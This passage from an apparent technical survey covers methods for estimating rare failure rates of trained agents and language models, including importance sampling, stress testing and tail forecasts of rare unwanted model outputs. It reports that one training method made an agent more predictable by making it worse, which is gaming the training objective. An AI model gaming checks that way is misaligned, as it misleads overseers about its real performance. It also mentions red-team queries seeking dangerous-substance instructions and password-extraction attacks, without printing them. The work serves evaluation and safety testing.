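No published study appears to have trained a predictor on the failures of older language models and used it to find or count the rare failures of a newer one. *FailureScope* comes closest because it predicts the failures of held-out models, but those failures are common. To test such a predictor properly, researchers would first need to count a new model's rare failures in a very long random test, as Uesato and colleagues did for their driving and humanoid agents. Most research on rare failures in language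 models instead starts from the outputs of the model under test.

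## Checks and substitutes for a single agent

Whether a failure predictor works for the target agent depends on the target's own failures, and the tester may not have seen any. Several quick checks can still expose a bad predictor. They are good at finding false alarms but poor at finding dangerous situations that the predictor rates as safe. For example, the agent with two failure regions fails 5% of the time in region A and half the time in region B, and each region accounts for half of its failure rate of 0.0001. The misleading predictor is correct in A but gives B the same value as the safe situations, 0.000001.

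### Leaving out whole agents

Developers usually check a classifier on examples they kept out of its training data, as Uesato and colleagues did with held-out episodes. If developers pick the held-out episodes at random, nearly every checkpoint contributes episodes to both the training and held-out sets. The check then shows only that the classifier works in new situations for agents already represented in its training data.

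Leaving out whole agents is a harder test. If the agents are checkpoints from a training run, the tester can fit the predictor to checkpoints from the first 60% of the run and test it on those from the next 10%, then fit it to the first 70% and test it on the next 10%, and so on. The order matters because the target usually comes after all the source agents. Testing on a checkpoint from the middle of the run, with known neighbours on both sides, would test only interpolation.

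Suppose an agent starts to crash on long straights 65% of the way through training. A random split puts some of those crashes in the predictor's training set, so the predictor learns about them and passes the test. A predictor trained only on data from the first 60% of the agent's training rates the straights as safe and misses the crashes, which shows the tester that training can create new failure modes. But splitting the data by time cannot reveal a failure mode that first appears in the target agent.

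The sample size in this check is the number of agents, regardless of how many episodes each one ran. The 2018 predictor found failures quickly for all five humanoid agents. Even if those five were a random sample of similar agents, the method could still fail on up to 45% of all such agents, at 95% confidence. Neighbouring checkpoints are weaker evidence, because they are so alike that ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

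### The latest checkpoints that still fail

The most useful agents to leave out of the predictor's training are those closest to the target that still fail often enough to study. If a late checkpoint fails once in 100 episodes, a log of 10,000 random episodes contains about 100 failures. The tester can check whether a predictor trained on earlier checkpoints predicted each one. If the predictor misses a tenth of the failures, a random sample of 29 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one that it missed.

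A failure mode that matters for the target may account for very few of an earlier checkpoint's failures, though. If region B adds 0.00005 to the failure rate of both agents, it causes half of the target's failures but only one in 200 of the checkpoint's. A sample of 100 checkpoint failures then has a 39% chance of including at least one from B. If the checkpoint instead failed once in 1,000 episodes, B would cause one in 20 of its failures, but collecting 100 failures would take about 100,000 episodes. For either checkpoint or the target, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in B takes about 60,000 random episodes. The tester saves runs only if the checkpoint's episodes are already logged or if the failure mode was more common in the checkpoint than in the target.

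### Predicted and observed failures

After running the target on situations chosen by the predictor, the tester can compare the number of failures with the number predicted, which is the sum of f over those runs. The table shows the averages for 1,000 importance sampling runs at α = 1/2.

| Error in f | Failures predicted | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 158 |
| 0.9 in a harmless 1% of situations | 878 | 5 |
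| 100 times too low in B (0.005) | 49 | 64 |
| 0.000001 everywhere outside A | 9.1 | 9.2 |

The false alarm in the second row is obvious. The underestimate in the third row is harder to see, because chance alone would often produce a gap of seven failures. Grouping the runs by f reveals it. About 31 runs have an f of 0.005, which predicts 0.15 failures among them, but about 15 fail. An error that multiplies every f by the same factor is harmless, so the tester should allow for any such factor before comparing the groups.

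In the last row, the two numbers agree even though the predictor misses half of the target's failures, because the situations that the tester runs hardly ever include B. A single failure outside A would be strong evidence against the predictor, which predicts 0.0008 such failures in 1,000 runs, but the actual chance of seeing one is only 4%.

### What the weights can show

The usual checks on the importance weights also miss this error, but the tester can make one of them more sensitive by calculating the effective sample size from the failures alone. Nine failures in A have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 9. Adding one failure in B lowers it to 1.1, which shows that the estimate depends almost entirely on one run. However, the check cannot reveal the error until a failure in B occurs.

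The tester can also calculate weights for situations the agent has never run, because the weights depend only on f and K. With the misleading predictor, every situation outside A has a weight of 1.22. Guided testing therefore visits these situations, which make up 99.9% of the total, slightly less often than random testing would. 1,000 guided runs provide about as much evidence about them as 820 random runs.

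Some predictors would produce much larger weights. If f were one in 10 billion outside A, the weight there would be 23, and the tester would need 1.4 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure in B. A *defensive mixture* limits this damage. Before each test, the tester draws a situation from the environment's own distribution with probability λ and uses the predictor's proposal q otherwise. (This λ has nothing to do with the error term in domain adaptation.) The combined proposal is

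q_λ(x) = λ p_X(x) + (1 − λ) q(x).

The second term is never negative, so q_λ(x) is at least λ p_X(x), and the weight satisfies

w(x) = p_X(x) / q_λ(x) ≤ 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, which also limits the variance. Let U be what a single run contributes to the estimate. The average of U² equals the average of w(X) f\*(X) over situations as they occur in the environment, so it is at most p/λ, compared with p for plain Monte Carlo. The mixture therefore needs at most about 1/λ times as many runs as random testing for the same precision, however bad the predictor is.

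This safeguard adds few runs when the predictor is good. With a perfect predictor and λ = 0.1, the two-region example needs 96 runs instead of 85 to reach a relative standard error of 30%.

A theorem by Arief and colleagues describes a case where the mixture would help a great deal. The tester draws a number from a standard bell curve, and the number counts as a failure if it is very high or very low, for example above 3 or below −2. The proposal is centred on the high failures only. With those limits, 94% of failures are low, but the proposal reaches them about three times in 10 million runs. The estimate settles at one-eighteenth of the true rate, and its calculated error looks reasonable. If a tenth of the tests come from the original bell curve, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of including a low failure.

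The mixture works there because low numbers are fairly common in the original distribution, but region B is rare in its own environment. With the misleading predictor, mixing raises the chance of seeing a failure in B in 1,000 runs from 4.0% to 4.1% at λ = 0.1 and to 4.4% at λ = 0.5. Purely random tests give a 4.9% chance.

### Running random tests in parallel

Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard in which the tester runs random testing and the guided method side by side. If the random tests find "at least several" failures, the tester uses the random estimate, and otherwise the guided one. They say this takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone, and refer to other work for ways to combine estimates with better guarantees.

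In the two-region example, if each method gets 1,000 runs, there is an 8.7% chance that at least one of the 2,000 runs fails in B. If the two methods share 1,000 runs, the chance is 4.4%. Even a failure in B would not usually change the reported rate, because changing it takes several failures. If "several" means three, the random tests produce that many about once in 6,500 attempts, so the tester almost always keeps a guided estimate that is half the true rate.

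The switching rule can also introduce an error. If one failure is expected in the random tests, three or more will occur in 8% of cases, and the tester will then switch to an estimate at least three times too high. A defensive mixture with λ = 1/2 avoids this because it combines all the runs in one estimate. Like the switching rule, it needs at most about twice as many runs as random testing.

Uesato and colleagues defend their method mainly by arguing that random testing is unlikely to reveal any failure in a practical amount of testing, so almost any guided search is an improvement. This is a good argument for using the method to search for failures, but a weaker one for using it to produce an estimate that a carmaker will rely on to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell.

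### A limit on unpredicted failures

The tester may want to show that failures outside the predicted region add less than ε to the failure rate. Let r be the share of situations outside the region. If failures there add exactly ε, a random situation from outside the region causes a failure with probability ε/r. Ruling out a failure probability p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs without a failure, so the tester needs about 3r/ε such runs outside the region. Region A contains only one situation in 1,000, so r is 0.999 and the tester needs about 3/ε runs. Showing that failures outside A add less than 0.00001 to the failure rate takes about 300,000 runs, which is about as many as the tester would need without a predictor.

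Without further assumptions, a cleverer choice of situations cannot reduce the number of runs below 3r/ε. The agent might fail with the same small probability everywhere outside the region, in which case a test's chance of passing doesn't depend on which situation the tester picks.

A tester with the misleading predictor can use the same calculation to report the results honestly. About 817 of the 1,000 guided runs take place outside A, usually without a failure. The estimate for A is about 0.00005, and the 95% upper limit for everything else is 3/817, or 0.0037. That limit is 37 times the agent's true failure rate, so the guided runs provide hardly any information about failures outside A, though they measure those in A well.

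### Methods that need no other agents

Several methods use only the target agent. Each relies on an assumption about the target itself or about how the tester searches, instead of the assumption that related agents fail in related ways.

| Method | What the tester must measure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certifiable importance sampling | Whether each run fails | Making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe |
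| Cross-entropy method | How close each run came to failure | Near misses lead to every failure mode, and the proposal can cover them all |
| Multilevel splitting | How close each run came to failure | Altered copies of near misses spread to every failure mode |
| Adaptive stress testing | Whether each run fails, and how likely its disturbances were | The search does not get stuck on a less likely failure |
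| Tail extrapolation | The risk in each situation as a number | The riskiest tested situations follow the same trend as the untested ones |

### Certifiable importance sampling

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* shows how to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that holds even if the classifier used in the calculation is poor. The method relies on *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if the agent fails in one situation, it also fails in every situation that is at least as extreme in all respects. For example, if tracks differ only in how sharp the bend is and how slippery the surface is, an agent that crashes on one track will also crash on any track that is both sharper and more slippery. A safe run on one track therefore shows that the agent would also be safe on every track that is milder in both respects.

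The method has two stages:

1. Run the agent on situations chosen by some general search method, and record which ones it passes.
2. Mark every situation that is milder in all respects than a passed one as cleared.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from passes, and adjust its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside the cleared area.
4. Treat all other situations as possible failures. Find the most likely situation in each part of this region, called a *dominating point*, and centre one component of the proposal on each.
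5. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region.

The last two steps make up the second stage and need no more runs of the agent, because the network's output determines whether a situation belongs to the region. If monotonicity holds, the region contains every true failure. A poor network makes the region too large, so the limit is less useful but still valid.

The paper tests this on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 4 in 10^24. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of the two points and underestimated the probability by about half, although its calculated relative error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The new method's upper and lower limits always contained the true value.

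In a second test, an automated car follows a human driver whose acceleration changes at random 15 times in a minute. The paper calculates that 1,000 simulation runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to tell whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million. Plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. This test has no independent figure for the true crash rate, and the paper says the driving task is only close to monotone.

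A trained agent can easily break the monotonicity assumption. The 2018 driving agent practised on sharper bends than those in its tests, so an agent like it might handle a very sharp bend well and still crash on a moderate one. The proof also assumes that each situation always ends the same way, but the two-region agent passes half of its tests in B by chance. After one lucky pass, the method would count every milder situation as safe, including dangerous ones, and its upper limit could then be too low. The method also requires a known distribution of situations, and its published form assumes bell curves.

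### Using near misses

The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting are staged methods that need a graded score, such as how close the car came to the wall. In the cross-entropy method, the tester runs the agent on random situations, keeps those with the worst scores, and adjusts a proposal distribution to produce more like them. The tester repeats this with a stricter cut-off each time until the proposal distribution produces failures, then uses that distribution for importance sampling.

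Multilevel splitting skips the importance weights. It writes the failure probability as a product,

p = P(score passes level 1) × P(passes level 2, given level 1) × …,

and estimates each factor separately. To estimate the later factors, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of the situations that passed the previous level. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues brought rare-event simulation to the testing of complete self-driving systems in 2018.

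Uesato and colleagues rejected both methods because the outcomes in their two tasks were binary, but they did not test this argument. The tasks may not have been strictly binary, since the lowest height of the humanoid's head or the car's smallest distance from a wall could have served as a score. Near misses helped in the later driving and humanoid searches by Biagiola and Tonella.

Such a score may still lead the search to only some of the failures. Suppose a car drifts towards the wall on sharp bends but stays in the middle of long straights until it suddenly loses control. The near misses all come from bends, so each stage concentrates the tests there and the search misses the crashes on straights. Arief and colleagues warn that both methods can underestimate the failure rate in this way without the usual diagnostics showing it.

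*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the single most likely failure rather than a failure rate, using a learning adversary like the one that Corso and Kochenderfer trained. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give the adversary a very large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. In one of their examples, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the penalty for an episode without a collision grows with the pedestrian's final distance from the car. This distance term gives the adversary a graded signal early in training. It is optional, and they leave it out of their example with aircraft collision-avoidance software.

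Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of each other failure. This limit does not apply to their combined probability, because an agent could have thousands of different failures that are each slightly less likely. They also acknowledge that the search can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest situations

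*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures that appear only when a model answers far more queries than its developers tested. The method starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. This is f\*(x) with the query as the initial condition. A query with a probability of 0.1% will nearly always pass a single test, but its probability still shows how close it is to causing a failure.

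The forecast uses the score ψ = −ln(−ln f\*), which rises with the probability. For the ten highest-scoring queries in the test set, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. In a set of n queries, the highest score should be near the point where S is 1/n, so the forecast is −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability above 0.06% (ψ = −2) and the top 0.1% are above 1.1% (ψ = −1.5). If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the highest ψ. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is ψ = −0.5, which means a query that triggers the behaviour about 19% of the time.

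Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, though many of the probabilities were extremely small.

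The same forecasts can also give the probability that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, which is closer to the failure rate a carmaker wants. From 1,000 queries, the average error in this probability was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. Both errors are far larger than the factor of three that Uesato and colleagues allowed.

For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific answer directly from the language model. A tester of a driving agent would have to estimate each f\*(x) by running the same situation many times, which takes more computation. Jones and colleagues tried this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 answers per query. In three cases out of four, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

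Many agents would not provide enough points to fit the line. Among 1,000 random situations, the two-region agent meets about one from A and usually none from B. It never fails in the others, so their failure probability is zero and ψ is undefined. The method needs risk to rise gradually from ordinary situations to dangerous ones. It also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as test queries, although Jones and colleagues note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

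*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares importance sampling with a different kind of extrapolation, based on the model's internal calculations. On small language models, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

### Training an agent to have predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyse when the straight-line forecast goes wrong. They show that if the tail of the scores is straight, the forecast tends to be too high, which is safer than being too low. It can be far too low if the test set misses a rare group of very dangerous situations. This is the two-region problem again, and no line fitted to the ordinary situations can reveal the missing group.

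They built this problem into a small navigation task on an eight-by-eight grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The agent's score for each layout was its expected *regret*, the reward it would lose compared with the best possible route. A test set contained 0.15 trap layouts on average, so it had none 86% of the time. The larger set, which represented real use, contained about three trap layouts.

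Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the agent to make its own worst scores easier to forecast. At each step they randomly split a pool of layouts into a small test set and a large one, made a forecast from the small set, and adjusted the agent to reduce the forecast's error. Early versions of the training often made the agent more predictable by making it worse. In an illustrative run, a language model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt was 35%, and the actual chance was 93%. After training without a safeguard, the forecast was 98% and nearly correct. In their main experiments they therefore blocked any change that would raise the risk of failure on a task.

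With this safeguard, the squared forecast error on the grid fell 14-fold, and the agent's worst regret fell to less than a third of its original value. Ordinary training to reduce regret cut the forecast error 15-fold. The new method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, which brought the improvement to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training. In the password task, the new method cut the error about 60-fold without that correction, while every alternative cut it less than 20-fold.

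The training pools came from the same mixture as the test layouts, so the agent had already encountered layouts full of traps. In the password task, the held-out passwords were new, but the kinds of attack were the same as in training. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore show that training can correct for a rare group of situations that the developers have already collected. They leave naturally occurring rare failures to future work.
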